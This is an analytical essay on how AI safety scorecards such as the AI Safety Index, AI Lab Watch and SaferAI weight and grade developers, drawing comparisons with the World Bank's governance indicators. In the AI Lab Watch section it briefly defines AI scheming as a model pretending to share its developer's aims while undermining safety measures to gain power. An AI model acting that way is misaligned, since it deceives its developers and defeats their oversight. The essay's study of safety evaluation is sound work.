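| Existential Safety | 0.57 | 0.95 | 10.7% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.04 | 0.97 | 19.8% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| Information Sharing | 0.95 | 0.99 | 18.5% | 19.4% | 27.0% |

Existential Safety has a stated weight of 17 percent but accounted for about 11 percent of the variance in July 2026, because its grades ranged only from F to D+. Governance and Accountability accounted for about 20 percent, because its grades ranged from F to B. The governance grades account for more than a third of the gap in letter-grade totals between Anthropic and OpenAI, while the existential safety grades account for none of it.

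These figures can change a good deal between editions without any decision by the Future of Life Institute. In its July 2025 edition, grades for Information Sharing ranged from F to A−, and the domain accounted for 27 percent of the variance. In the December edition, the lowest grade was a D−, and the domain's share fell to 19 percent. The number of developers also grew from seven to eight and then to nine, which alone can change the spread of grades.

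Paruolo and colleagues would object to this method because effective weights can be negative, when a domain's scores tend to fall as the total rises, and so are not true shares of variance. None is negative here. They prefer to measure how much the variance of the totals would fall, on average, if one component were held fixed. If the relationship between the component and the total is linear, this equals their squared correlation, which is used here because nine developers are too few to fit a curve with any confidence. By this measure, Existential Safety, at 0.90, looks as important as most other domains. Current Harms is lower, at 0.67, and the remaining four range from 0.89 to 0.98.

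The squared correlation and the effective weight disagree because the developers with the best existential safety grades also have the best grades in other domains. Existential safety grades so closely track the others that they predict the totals fairly well, even though they add little to the gaps between developers. The squared correlation would be high even for a domain that the institute left out of the total, provided it followed the others closely. The effective weight is therefore the better guide to what produced the differences between developers.

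A low effective weight is not necessarily a fault. If nearly every developer is unprepared for systems that match or exceed human abilities, they should get similarly low grades in a domain that measures preparation. Those grades still lower the totals. Leaving out Existential Safety would raise Anthropic's average from 2.55 to 2.80, and the average of all nine developers from 1.08 to 1.21. The low effective weight also does not reduce the reward for improving. A developer that went from an F to a C in Existential Safety would gain a third of a grade point overall, the same as from a two-point rise in any other domain.

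Because the AI Safety Index weights its areas equally, a developer can offset a one-point fall in Existential Safety with a one-point rise in Information Sharing. Paruolo and colleagues describe this as substitution. The ratio of two stated weights sets the rate at which strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Gisselquist raises a similar difficulty with governance, where one might argue that a country without basic security should score zero whatever its other results. A compiler who took that view of existential safety would need a minimum standard or a different formula, because giving it a larger weight in an average would still let high scores elsewhere offset a low one.

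### The same calculation for the other scorecards

The gap between stated and effective weights is much wider in AI Lab Watch. These figures are also new calculations, based on the rounded percentages that Stein-Perlman published for seven developers in July 2025.

| Domain in AI Lab Watch | Range of scores | Stated weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0–44% | 27% | 47% |
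| Scheming risk prevention | 2–8% | 21% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 0–68% | 14% | 31% |
| Misuse prevention | 0–12% | 12% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 0–5% | 12% | 2% |
| Sharing information on risks | 0–35% | 8% | 8% |
| Planning | 0–26% | 6% | 4% |

An AI model is scheming when it pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman gave preventing scheming the second-largest weight, but no developer scored above 8 percent on it, so it accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in total scores. Risk assessment and safety research together account for nearly four fifths of the variance, although their stated weights add up to 41 percent. Anthropic scored 27 percent and Meta 5 percent mostly because Anthropic tests its models for dangerous capabilities and supports safety research. Readers can learn very little from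 the totals about which developer is better prepared for scheming.

Changing the stated weights makes less difference. With equal weights for all seven domains, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI keep their order, though Meta and xAI tie at about 4 percent.

SaferAI's four domains also contribute unequally, despite their equal stated weights. The rounded scores of the 12 developers give effective weights of about 32 percent for risk governance, 31 percent for risk treatment (the measures that reduce risk), 20 percent for risk identification and 17 percent for risk analysis. Governance scores ranged from 7 to 49 percent, but risk analysis scores only from 5 to 28 percent. Stated and effective weights also differ within the domains. The search for unknown risks has 5 percent of the overall stated weight, but it barely affects the ranking because Stelling and colleagues gave every developer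 between 0 and 10 percent for it.

In all three scorecards, a safety problem that no developer has addressed well contributes little to the differences between developers' overall scores, however much weight the compilers give it. The ranking depends mainly on other things, so readers who want to know about such problems have to look at the domain scores.

### Whether other weights would change the ranking

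If one developer does at least as well as another in every domain, no set of positive weights can reverse their order, so looking for such pairs is a simple way to test a ranking. By letter grade, every pair among the top four developers in the July 2026 index meets this condition. Anthropic matches or beats OpenAI in all six domains, OpenAI matches or beats Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind beats Meta in every one. Athanassoglou (2013) proposed a more general approach to uncertain weights, which treats each possible set of weights as a vote on the ranking, and on the letter grades no vote would reverse the order of these four.

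The letter grades hide some differences. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a C+ in Risk Assessment, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI leads there. Enough weight on that domain would put OpenAI first. Judging by the published overall scores and the width of the C+ band, the domain would need more than half of the total weight if the other five shared the rest equally. Google DeepMind could also be slightly ahead of OpenAI in Current Harms or Information Sharing, where they have the same grades. Google DeepMind's lead over Meta is more secure, because its grade is at least one step higher in every domain.

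Meta's fourth place is less secure against the developers below it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C− in Current Harms, while Meta got a D−. If the other domains shared the remaining weight equally, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta once the weight on Current Harms exceeded 39 percent. That is more than twice the domain's actual weight, so most reasonable changes to the weights would leave Meta in fourth place.

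Another test is to leave out one domain at a time and average the other five. Omitting Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety or Information Sharing leaves the letter-grade order of all nine developers unchanged. Without Governance and Accountability, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai tie. Leaving out Current Harms has a larger effect on the lower half of the table:

| Developer | Average of six domain letters | Average without Current Harms |
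|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.14 |

xAI rises from seventh to fifth. It failed Current Harms but got a D− in Risk Assessment, which both Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai failed, and a D in Safety Frameworks, where they got a D−. A reader could have good reasons for this omission. Someone concerned only with catastrophic risks might set aside most of what Current Harms covers, as Stein-Perlman did when he chose the domains of AI Lab Watch.

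Reducing the weight of Current Harms has less effect than removing it. When scores are calculated from the letter grades, xAI passes Z.ai if the domain's weight falls below about 11 percent, but passes Alibaba Cloud only below about 3 percent. The unrounded scores might give a different result. Without Current Harms, xAI takes fifth place if its F stands for a score near zero, but not if it stands for one just under 0.7.

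Doubling or tripling the weight of Existential Safety would not change the order of the six developers from Meta down on the letter grades, because all six failed that domain. Weighting each domain by its number of indicators, which would give Information Sharing 27 percent and Governance and Accountability 11 percent, also does not change the letter-grade ranking of all nine developers. The index is therefore fairly robust to the choice of domain weights, except for the places just below Meta. Nobody outside the panel can run the equivalent test on the indicators.

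### The case for and against discretion

The Future of Life Institute says it gives reviewers discretion over weights so that they can emphasise what they consider most critical. Its findings on Meta show why this can be useful. Meta's whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but the institute reports that the company enforces a non-disparagement agreement and suppresses dissent in other ways. Under fixed weights, the policy would still earn its share of the marks, whereas a reviewer with discretion can decide that it is worth little if employees have reason to fear using it. Compilers could write rules for this, but they would have to anticipate every case in which one indicator undermines another.

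Discretion also lets reviewers adjust to differences between developers. Protection against fine-tuning, for example, matters more for a developer of open-weight models than for one that keeps its models on its own servers. A fixed checklist may also reward documents more than good practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could satisfy their indicators with badly designed processes, such as one with a danger threshold too high to be useful. And if developers knew the exact weights, they could concentrate on the points that are easiest to earn.

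The main drawback is that nobody can reproduce the grade. Suppose two reviewers agree that a developer deserves a B for its legal structure and a D for each of the three whistleblowing indicators. If one reviewer weights all four indicators equally, the average is 1.5, a D+. If the other gives half the weight to legal structure and half to the three whistleblowing indicators combined, the average is 2.0, a C. Readers would see only the average of the two grades and could not tell whether the reviewers disagreed about the developer's conduct or about the importance of legal structure.

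This makes changes over time harder to interpret. If the more generous reviewer left the panel, the developer's grade would fall without any change in its behaviour. The panel for the July 2026 edition was largely unchanged but gained one member, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford. A reviewer might also weight the same indicator differently for different developers. Readers can't tell from the published grades when this is the adjustment for context that the institute wants and when it is inconsistency. The institute acknowledges a tension between reviewers' discretion and full consistency.

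This arrangement does poorly by Gisselquist's priorities. She would accept debatable weights, since no theory can settle them, but she treats replicability as a basic requirement and expects compilers to show that they did not choose weights to suit a result. SaferAI comes much closer to this standard, although its staff still have to judge whether a commitment deserves 25 or 50 percent.

The institute could keep most of the benefits of discretion and still let outsiders check the grades. Reviewers can already write a short justification for each grade. They could also give each indicator a rough score and weight, and explain any grade that departs from the resulting average. If the institute published these without the reviewers' names, a reader could see that a reviewer had marked Meta down because of its non-disparagement agreement, and could recalculate the grade without that adjustment.

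## Comparing developers on uneven evidence

Even with sensible weights, a comparison is unfair if the compilers know much more about some subjects than others. Two countries' WGI scores often rest on different sets of sources, and critics have objected to this since 2006. The amount of evidence available varies even more between AI developers, who control most of it.

### Different sources for different countries

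Only some WGI sources cover most of the world. S&P Global's risk scores cover 210 economies, while Afrobarometer covers 43, Latinobarómetro 18 and the Arab Barometer 16, according to Jiang and colleagues. The World Bank's own country assessment, one of the heavily weighted sources, covers 87 economies, mostly poorer ones, so it counts toward Zambia's score but not Norway's.

Knack (2006), in *Measuring Corruption in Eastern Europe and Central Asia*, found that the 2004 Control of Corruption scores for the region's 27 countries were based on 23 different combinations of sources. Only four pairs of countries shared a combination: Russia and Poland (14 sources), Estonia and Romania (13), Bulgaria and Lithuania (12), and Croatia and Latvia (11). Anyone who compared Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania was therefore comparing scores based on three different sets of sources.

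Uneven evidence affects what the scores mean as well as how accurate they are. Knack points out that a composite index defines corruption only by what its sources measure, so changing the sources changes the definition. Suppose two countries are equally corrupt, with honest clerks and dishonest ministers. If the index rates the first using only a survey of small firms, which mostly deal with clerks, and the second using only the judgments of experts who follow ministers and public contracts, the first will look less corrupt.

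Comparing a single country's scores over time has the same problem. Only four of the 27 countries had the same sources in 2002 and 2004. In *Uses and Abuses of Governance Indicators*, Arndt and Oman (2006) also doubted that WGI scores from different years are comparable. The World Bank had 11 sources for 1996 and now has 35 in all, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the world averages can come partly from changes in the mix of sources.

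### Putting regional sources on a common scale

The World Bank's solution relies on the countries in a regional survey also appearing in global sources. The model uses those countries to work out how the survey's scale relates to the global one.

Suppose a survey of 20 African countries gives them an average score of 0.40 for control of corruption, and its scores rise by 0.1 for each standard deviation of governance. In global sources, the same countries average 0.6 standard deviations below the world average. A country that scores 0.45 in the survey is half a standard deviation above the average of the 20, which puts it 0.1 standard deviations below the world average. An analyst who had only the survey, and mistook its average for the world's, would have put the country 0.5 above.

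In their 2007 reply to the critics, Kaufmann and colleagues argued that the model converts different sources into comparable units. This deals with differences of scale, but Knack had objected that the sources measure different things. A survey of petty bribery still does not measure corruption among ministers after it is converted into standard deviations. The margin of error allows for such mismatches only if they are independent across sources, and they are not independent if most of one country's sources lean towards petty bribery.

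Rescaling also limits what a regional source can contribute. The model matches the survey's long-run average to the global sources' average for the same countries, so the survey can change the order of countries within Africa but can hardly change where Africa stands in the world. If the global sources rate the whole continent too low, the rescaled survey scores will be too low as well.

Knack proposed a tool on the WGI website that would compare two countries using only the sources they share. Users can now make such comparisons from the component data that the World Bank publishes, but they have to discard sources that cover only one of the two countries. A comparison of Ghana with Peru would leave out both Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, two of the main records of what Ghanaians and Peruvians think of their governments.

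### Three ways to treat a gap

When a source does not cover a country, the World Bank leaves it out and averages the rest. This gives the same estimate as assuming that the missing source would have exactly matched the estimate from the others. The margin of error is wider with fewer sources. If every source has an error variance of 0.5, the 90 percent interval is about ±0.38 on the model's scale for a country with nine sources and ±0.62 for a country with three.

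Ignoring missing data is fair if the reason it is missing has nothing to do with the quality of government. Afrobarometer, for example, does not cover Peru because it surveys only African countries. Other gaps are related to the quality of government, because pollsters can rarely work freely in a dictatorship or a war zone.

AI scorecards often count missing information as a failure. Stelling and colleagues give a safety framework 0 percent for any criterion it does not mention. The AI Safety Index has no published rule for missing information, so each reviewer decides, but the grades suggest that silence usually lowers a developer's grade substantially. In Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute reports that the five developers below the leading group and Meta offered little of substance to assess, and four of them got an F.

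The choice of rule can matter more than anything the compilers observe. Suppose a domain has six indicators and the highest possible mark is 4.3. Reviewers have evidence on three indicators, each worth 2.0 (a C), and none on the other three.

| Treatment of the three gaps | Calculation | Score | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | (2.0 + 2.0 + 2.0)/3 | 2.0 | C |
| Count them as zero | (2.0 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 | 1.0 | D |
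| Treat them as unknown | from (6.0 + 0)/6 to (6.0 + 3 × 4.3)/6 | 1.0 to 3.15 | D to B |

A competitor that discloses everything and earns 1.5 on all six indicators would rank below the secretive developer if reviewers ignore gaps (1.5 to 2.0) and above it if they count gaps as zeros (1.5 to 1.0). If they treat gaps as unknown, they cannot rank the two. The secretive developer's range of possible scores shrinks as evidence accumulates, but with only one of the six indicators missing, it would still run from 1.67 to 2.38, or from a D+ to a C+.

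Publishing such ranges would accurately show what an index's compilers know, but the ranges for the least open developers would be too wide to use. The WGI avoid this problem with the assumption that the missing sources would resemble the available ones. That assumption is much weaker when the developer being assessed decides which evidence to release.

### When silence is itself a failing

A developer can choose what to hide, which a country covered by Afrobarometer cannot easily do. Suppose a developer would earn 2.0 on each of three indicators and 0.5 on each of the other three. If it discloses everything, it averages 1.25. If it withholds evidence on the three weak indicators, it scores 2.0 when reviewers ignore gaps and 1.0 when they count gaps as zeros. Counting gaps as zeros therefore rewards disclosure, even though it may misstate what the developer does.

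Economists have a related argument, known as unravelling. If developers can easily prove the quality of their safety testing, the best ones will do so. Readers will then think less of the rest, which gives the best of those a reason to publish too, and so on, until only the worst have anything to gain from silence. At that point readers are right to assume the worst of a silent developer. The argument holds only if developers have the information, can publish it easily and credibly, and care what these readers think.

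Whether a developer's silence should score zero therefore depends on the indicator. Some indicators in the AI Safety Index measure whether a developer has published something, such as the standing instructions it gives its models. A developer that has published nothing does not meet these indicators, so no evidence is missing. A zero is also reasonable when a developer promised to publish something and did not, or when a practice works only partly unless it is published. For example, a whistleblowing policy protects few employees if they cannot find it. Stelling and colleagues defend their zeros in this way. They chose practices that they think developers ought to document publicly, because outsiders cannot hold a company to an undocumented commitment.

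The case is weaker when publication would help attackers or expose a company to lawsuits, or when the company reports to a regulator in private. For example, the Future of Life Institute does not assess cybersecurity spending to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. It also concedes that because companies control what they disclose, poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety practice. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate developers with strong internal practices and sparse documents. They may also overrate developers with weak practices and detailed documents, and they mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised.

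A developer can also benefit from a lack of reports about it. One indicator in the Governance and Accountability domain covers a company's record with whistleblowers. An absence of reports could mean that staff have no complaints, that they are afraid to speak, or that no journalist has looked. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some of the institute's reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation. All three still got an F for the domain. Meta and OpenAI, which attract far more press coverage, had documented cases counted against them.

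### What the survey responses can show

Developers can fill gaps in the evidence by answering the institute's survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it for the July 2026 edition, and they hold the top five places. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 126 ways to choose five developers out of nine, so if answering had nothing to do with the grades, this exact pattern would have a 1 in 126 chance of occurring. But the pattern doesn't show that answering raised anyone's grade. A developer with a large safety team has more to report and more staff to complete the survey, and would probably have received a good grade without it.

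Answering the survey directly affects the overall score because it is one of the ten indicators in Information Sharing, but the effect is small. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, going from the worst mark to the best on this indicator would add 4.3/60, or 0.07, to the overall score. Meta leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.45, so this cannot explain Meta's position. It could explain Z.ai's, because Z.ai is only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Without the credit for answering, the two might swap places, and the pattern would disappear.

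The indirect effect could be larger, since reviewers also saw the survey answers under the relevant indicators. Sixteen of the 35 questions are about whistleblowing policies, which only Anthropic and OpenAI have published. Meta and Google DeepMind supplied evidence about theirs through the survey or related documents, and got a D+ and a C− in Governance and Accountability. Without any evidence on whistleblowing, they might have done worse.

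A company can also lose marks for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to its internal use of models, and it said that some of these tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then listed this among the industry's weaknesses. Z.ai answered the survey but still failed three domains.

A direct test would be easy to run because the grading sheets mark which evidence comes from the survey. The institute could ask a few extra reviewers to grade from sheets without the survey answers and compare the results with the panel's. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, interprets participation more generously. He told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that there was initially little interest in the survey and that the current response shows the companies care. He may be right, but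 the companies could also be responding because they care about their ranking.

### Chinese developers

The three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, are the closest equivalent to countries with regional sources, because much of the evidence about them comes from a different system. The Future of Life Institute tells its reviewers that comparing them fairly with American companies is challenging. American developers often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers more often face draft laws and government standards. It is not obvious whether companies are more likely to follow the commitments or the draft laws and standards, and the institute leaves that judgement to the reviewers.

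To help them, it summarises Chinese regulation at the start of the grading sheets and again in each domain. National laws and ministerial rules have the most force. They require companies to register algorithms, assess the security of services before release and label AI-made content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but regulators refer to them when judging whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. Drafts and policy plans carry no penalties, though companies often adjust to them early. The institute suggests that this system may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary safety commitments.

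These summaries are useful, but they do not convert the evidence to a common scale as the World Bank's rescaling does. The World Bank can convert an African survey to the global scale because global sources cover the same countries. To convert Chinese regulatory evidence into the terms of an American safety framework, the institute would need many developers with both kinds of evidence. It covers only nine developers in total, so reviewers have to rely on judgement.

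The summaries also describe what the law requires, which is the same for all three companies, and include little about what each one does. The institute notes that their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, so each company's grade is partly a grade for China. In Risk Assessment, which all three companies failed, reviewers can find little in the law to credit, because no binding national rule explicitly addresses the severe risks of the most advanced models.

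Some evidence does cover everyone. Outsiders can run safety benchmarks on any available model without help from its developer, and four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are benchmark results. If missing documents explain part of the Chinese developers' low grades, they should compare better in that domain than elsewhere. The letter grades give these averages:

| Group | Current Harms | Average of the other five domains |
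|---|---|---|
| Five American-owned developers | 1.48 | 1.65 |
| Three Chinese developers | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| Mistral | 0.00 | 0.14 |

The gap between the American-owned and Chinese developers is 0.11 in Current Harms and 1.33 elsewhere. Rounding exaggerates the second figure a little, but the published overall scores still imply a gap of about 1.2, far larger than the one in Current Harms.

This could be because reviewers grade missing evidence as failure, but there are two other possible explanations. Chinese developers may train their models to behave well while doing little about governance or extreme risks. Current Harms also includes reported incidents, which lowered the grades of Meta and xAI in particular, and an English-language research team may be less likely to hear about incidents at Chinese companies. A grade based only on the benchmarks would better test whether reviewers penalize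 missing evidence, but the institute doesn't publish one.

The table rules out a simple prejudice against Chinese companies, at least in Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat two American developers. Mistral, which is not Chinese, also got very low grades. Like the three Chinese companies, it lacks published safety documents in the areas outside Current Harms.

### Open-weight models

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Its models are open-weight, so the businesses that use them decide how to fine-tune and deploy them and can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also said that open models allow independent scrutiny, and that having a few companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk.

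This argument has some merit. A benchmark result for the bare model leaves out the controls that a bank or hospital builds around it, so reviewers lack evidence that Mistral doesn't have either. Publishing a model's weights also lets any researcher examine it without permission. The index gives no separate credit for that, although reviewers could count it under support for external safety research, which includes access to models.

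But openness cannot explain Mistral's grades. Only one of the 37 indicators directly concerns protection against fine-tuning. If it counts for a ninth of Current Harms, full marks on it would raise Mistral's overall score by at most 0.08, from 0.33 to 0.41, and leave the company in last place. Full marks for watermarking and user privacy as well would bring the score to about 0.57, which is still an F. Mistral also failed both Safety Frameworks and Governance and Accountability, and a company can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy whether or not it publishes its models.

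Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have also released the weights of many of their models, got a C− in Current Harms, where Mistral got an F. Mistral's argument covers only customers who want safety controls. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and a bank's or hospital's precautions won't prevent that. It is reasonable to hold the developer responsible for planning for such users, because it alone decides whether to release the weights.

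Mistral could have described its approach in the survey but did not respond. Its objection would be stronger if a developer of open-weight models had answered the survey fully, published a framework suited to open release, and still received low grades for lacking practices that make sense only for closed models.

### Developers without a safety framework

SaferAI avoids much of the problem of uneven evidence by using only one kind of document. Its first ratings, in 2024, drew on everything a developer had made public. Stelling and colleagues then restricted the evidence to safety frameworks, partly because larger developers publish more, which could give them an advantage. This resembles Knack's proposal to compare countries only on the sources they share, and it has the same drawback of covering fewer subjects.

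Four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index have no framework, so SaferAI's study does not rate them. Stelling and colleagues report in a footnote that Mistral and Z.ai (which they call by its former name, Zhipu AI) promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not done so, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise.

The ranking leaves out developers that have not published a framework. Cohere, a Canadian developer, published one and received the lowest score, 8 percent. Mistral would have scored 0 percent on all 65 criteria, but it does not appear in the table. This could discourage a company from publishing a weak first framework, which is the opposite of what SaferAI wants. Listing the absent companies below the table as "no framework published" would solve this without implying that their practices had been measured.

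The AI Safety Index does grade them. In Safety Frameworks, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, helped by their dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, got only a D. Low grades are easy to justify for Mistral and Z.ai, because both broke a public promise and the domain assesses published frameworks. For DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the lack of a framework shows that they have made no such public commitment, but it is weaker evidence about how they manage risks internally.

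### Shared test cases for reviewers

Two reviewers may grade the same evidence differently because one is stricter or less forgiving of gaps. Varieties of Democracy, a research project based in Sweden and one of the WGI's sources, faces a severe version of this problem. It asks several experts about each country, and most of them know only one country well. If the experts on one country are stricter than those on another, their ratings will show a difference between the countries that does not exist.

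The project deals with this partly by having some experts rate additional countries, and partly by using anchoring vignettes. These are short descriptions of imaginary countries that experts rate on the same scale as real ones. Suppose a vignette describes a country where officials sometimes want bribes for permits but judges are honest. One expert gives it a 2 out of 4 and another gives it a 3. Since both read the same description, the difference must come from how they use the scale. A 2 from the first expert for her own country then means about the same as a 3 from the second for his. A statistical model combines many such comparisons to estimate how strict and how consistent each expert is, and adjusts the ratings accordingly.

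Test cases would help the AI Safety Index less with ranking developers within a domain than with comparing letter grades across domains and editions. Each reviewer in a domain grades all nine developers, so a strict reviewer lowers all the grades roughly equally and the order stays the same. But different reviewers grade different domains, so part of the gap between grades for, say, Existential Safety and Information Sharing could reflect who graded them. The panel also changes between editions, and reusing the same test cases would show whether a new member was stricter than the others.

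Descriptions of imaginary developers could also show how reviewers treat missing evidence. The institute could describe three that differ only in outside testing before release. The first reports that it had none, the second says nothing about it, and the third says it gave the results to a regulator in confidence. A reviewer who gives the first two the same grade is treating silence as failure. To test for national bias, the institute could give half the panel a description of an American company and the other half the same description with the company identified as Chinese, though a panel of seven could detect only a large difference.

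Three test cases would add a third to the number of grades each reviewer has to give, but much less than a third to the reading, because a test case takes a paragraph and the real evidence fills many pages. But reviewers may judge a short paragraph about an unknown company differently from a thick file about a famous one, and the adjustment works only if they apply the same standards to both. With only seven reviewers, it would be safer to publish their grades for the test cases alongside the results than to correct the real grades by a formula. Test cases also address only differences between reviewers, so they would not help where a developer has never disclosed, for example, how it monitors its models.

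## Whether separate grades reflect one overall impression

Countries that score well on one dimension of the WGI usually score well on the other five, and companies' domain grades in the AI Safety Index follow a similar pattern. If the six grades for Anthropic and xAI all reflect one general opinion of each company, they give a reader only one reason to trust Anthropic more, rather than six separate reasons.

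### Six dimensions or one

Langbein and Knack (2008), in *The worldwide governance indicators and tautology*, argued that the six WGI scores do not usefully distinguish between aspects of governance. In their view, each score reflects how people see a country's governance in general, so researchers and aid agencies misuse the WGI when they treat Control of Corruption as a measure of corruption alone. They thought the same of Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. The journal version, Langbein and Knack (2010), has the title *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?*

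They compared three models of why the six scores are correlated, as Drumm (2015) explains in *Distinguishing Earth, Water, Fire, and Air*, an undergraduate thesis on measures of state capability:

- In the measurement model, one hidden quality, "good government", drives all six scores. Langbein and Knack tested this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could produce the observed correlations. If the hidden quality has a correlation of 0.9 with one score and 0.8 with another, the two scores should have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
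- In the causal model, the dimensions are distinct but affect one another. Weak accountability, for example, may let corruption grow. Langbein and Knack tested this with path analysis, a set of linked regressions. The one for Control of Corruption used the other five scores as predictors.
- The mixed model combines the two.

All three models fitted about equally well. Langbein and Knack concluded that the six scores appear to measure "the same broad concept".

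*Response to: "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?"*, a scathing reply by the WGI's founders (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2010), compares the argument to a mistake in an introductory statistics class. Graduates earn more than other people, perhaps because university teaches useful skills, or perhaps because clever people both go to university and earn more. The correlation between education and earnings fits both explanations, but nobody would conclude from this that the data are worthless.

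A simplified case with two scores illustrates Kaufmann and colleagues' point. Suppose Voice and Accountability and Control of Corruption have a correlation of 0.8. A regression of one on the other explains 0.8² = 64 percent of the variance, while a hidden factor related equally to both accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each. Both high percentages come from the same correlation. They also objected that the regressions are valid only if no hidden factor drives the scores and corruption does not affect accountability in return. Langbein and Knack's own measurement model assumes that a hidden factor does drive the scores.

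This reply is right about causes, but it simplifies the problem to two scores, and a single hidden factor always fits two scores. With six, the factor has to reproduce 15 correlations from only six numbers, one for each score, and it could easily fail. A good fit is therefore some evidence that the scores contain little besides a general assessment. How much else they appear to contain depends partly on the analyst. Drumm, who also rejected Langbein and Knack's reasoning, extracted two factors from the WGI, and four after pooling them with three other indices.

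When two dimensions are closely correlated, the gap between a country's scores on them may be too small to distinguish from error. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 and each score has a standard error of 0.23, the figure for a country with nine fairly good sources. The typical gap would be √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, and the uncertainty about it would be √(2 × 0.23²), or about 0.33, if the errors were independent. For most countries, a user could not tell whether the gap was real.

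This can affect which countries get aid. *Measuring Governance Using Cross-Country Perceptions Data* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2005) reports that to qualify for the main American programme that uses the WGI, a country had to score above the median of potentially eligible countries on Control of Corruption. A country with honest officials but poor public services might fail because of its general reputation. Drumm thinks the harm to aid decisions would be modest, because a fund that rewarded good governance in general would still reward roughly the right countries. He worries more about researchers who try to learn what corruption in particular does to an economy.

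### Three reasons why ratings move together

School grades can show the same pattern for three reasons. A pupil who works hard may earn good grades in both mathematics and history. A teacher who likes the pupil may be generous in both subjects. Or the school may count one project towards both grades.

If hard work explains both good grades, they have a real common cause and are correct. If the teacher's generosity explains them, that is a halo effect, and at least one grade is too high. If both grades count the same project, they have a shared input. The project may be excellent, but the two grades give a parent less evidence than they seem to, and if the teacher marked the project wrongly, both are wrong.

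All three can operate at once, and each produces positive correlations. To tell them apart, an outsider needs to know who gave the ratings, what they already thought of the subject, and which evidence they used for each grade.

### Whether rich countries get better ratings because they are rich

Critics of the WGI claimed that a country's wealth or recent growth influences how raters score its governance. An analyst who sees new airports and rising incomes may assume that the courts work well too, which would raise the country's scores on several dimensions together.

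In 2005, Kaufmann and colleagues accepted that such a halo was possible but thought it unlikely to add much to the correlation between governance and income. They attributed most of that correlation to the effect of good governance on growth, citing estimates that a one-standard-deviation improvement in governance roughly doubles or triples a country's income in the long run. In their 2007 reply to critics, they called the evidence for halo effects weak and said it might simply reflect a real link between good government and economic success.

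A halo can exist alongside a real link between income and governance, but even a large halo would leave much of that link in place. Suppose governance scores and income have a correlation of 0.8, and raters add 0.23 standard deviations to a country's score for each standard deviation of income, which would make the halo as large as the typical error in the WGI. Ignoring other errors, the true correlation would be about 0.71. If raters added 0.5 standard deviations instead, it would be about 0.58.

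This defence is weakest on the size of the error, because the World Bank's method cannot detect a halo effect that all its sources share.

The 2005 paper also includes a more direct test, based on a World Economic Forum survey of more than 8,000 firms in 104 countries. Kaufmann and colleagues compared firms' views on how easy it is to start a business with the number of days the law requires. The legal requirement explained 23 percent of the differences between countries in firms' views. Adding the WGI score for Control of Corruption raised the figure to 44 percent. They took this to mean that corruption affects how officials apply the rules.

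Kaufmann and colleagues recognised that unhappy firms might complain about everything, so they ran two checks. If firms were expressing general dissatisfaction, the official tax burden should also have predicted their answers about starting a business, but it did not. They then added the firms' opinions of regulation in general, which strongly predicted the answers, although corruption remained important. They concluded that vague, general answers might be a concern but could not account for the whole result.

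The tax check is fairly good evidence against a simple halo effect. The other check suggests that firms' general opinions influence their specific answers, or that starting a business really is easier where regulation is good. The corruption score is not independent of the survey, because the survey is one of its sources. Kaufmann and colleagues used the score from two years earlier to reduce this problem, but that would not remove the effect of a reputation that lasts for decades.

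### Why the WGI have no overall score

The World Bank publishes no overall governance score, partly because its separate scores draw on some of the same sources. Kaufmann and Kraay think it plausible that sources make independent errors within one dimension, but not across dimensions. If analysts at one rating firm are too kind to a country, they may raise its scores for regulation, courts and corruption together.

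An average of the six scores would therefore be less accurate than it looked. If the error in each score had a standard deviation of 0.23 and the errors were independent, the error in the average would have a standard deviation of 0.09. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.18. Kaufmann and Kraay consider margins of error essential for interpreting any governance score, so they preferred no overall score to one with a misleading margin.

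The 2025 revision strengthened the case for this policy. Staff used to assign each indicator to only one dimension, but they can now assign it to two. The development banks' rating of "transparency, accountability and corruption in the public sector" counts towards both Voice and Accountability and Control of Corruption. A question about property rights in the World Economic Forum's survey counts towards both Regulatory Quality and Rule of Law. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanically raises the correlations between dimensions. They say it causes no double counting because they never add the dimensions, but anyone who averages the six scores counts those answers twice.

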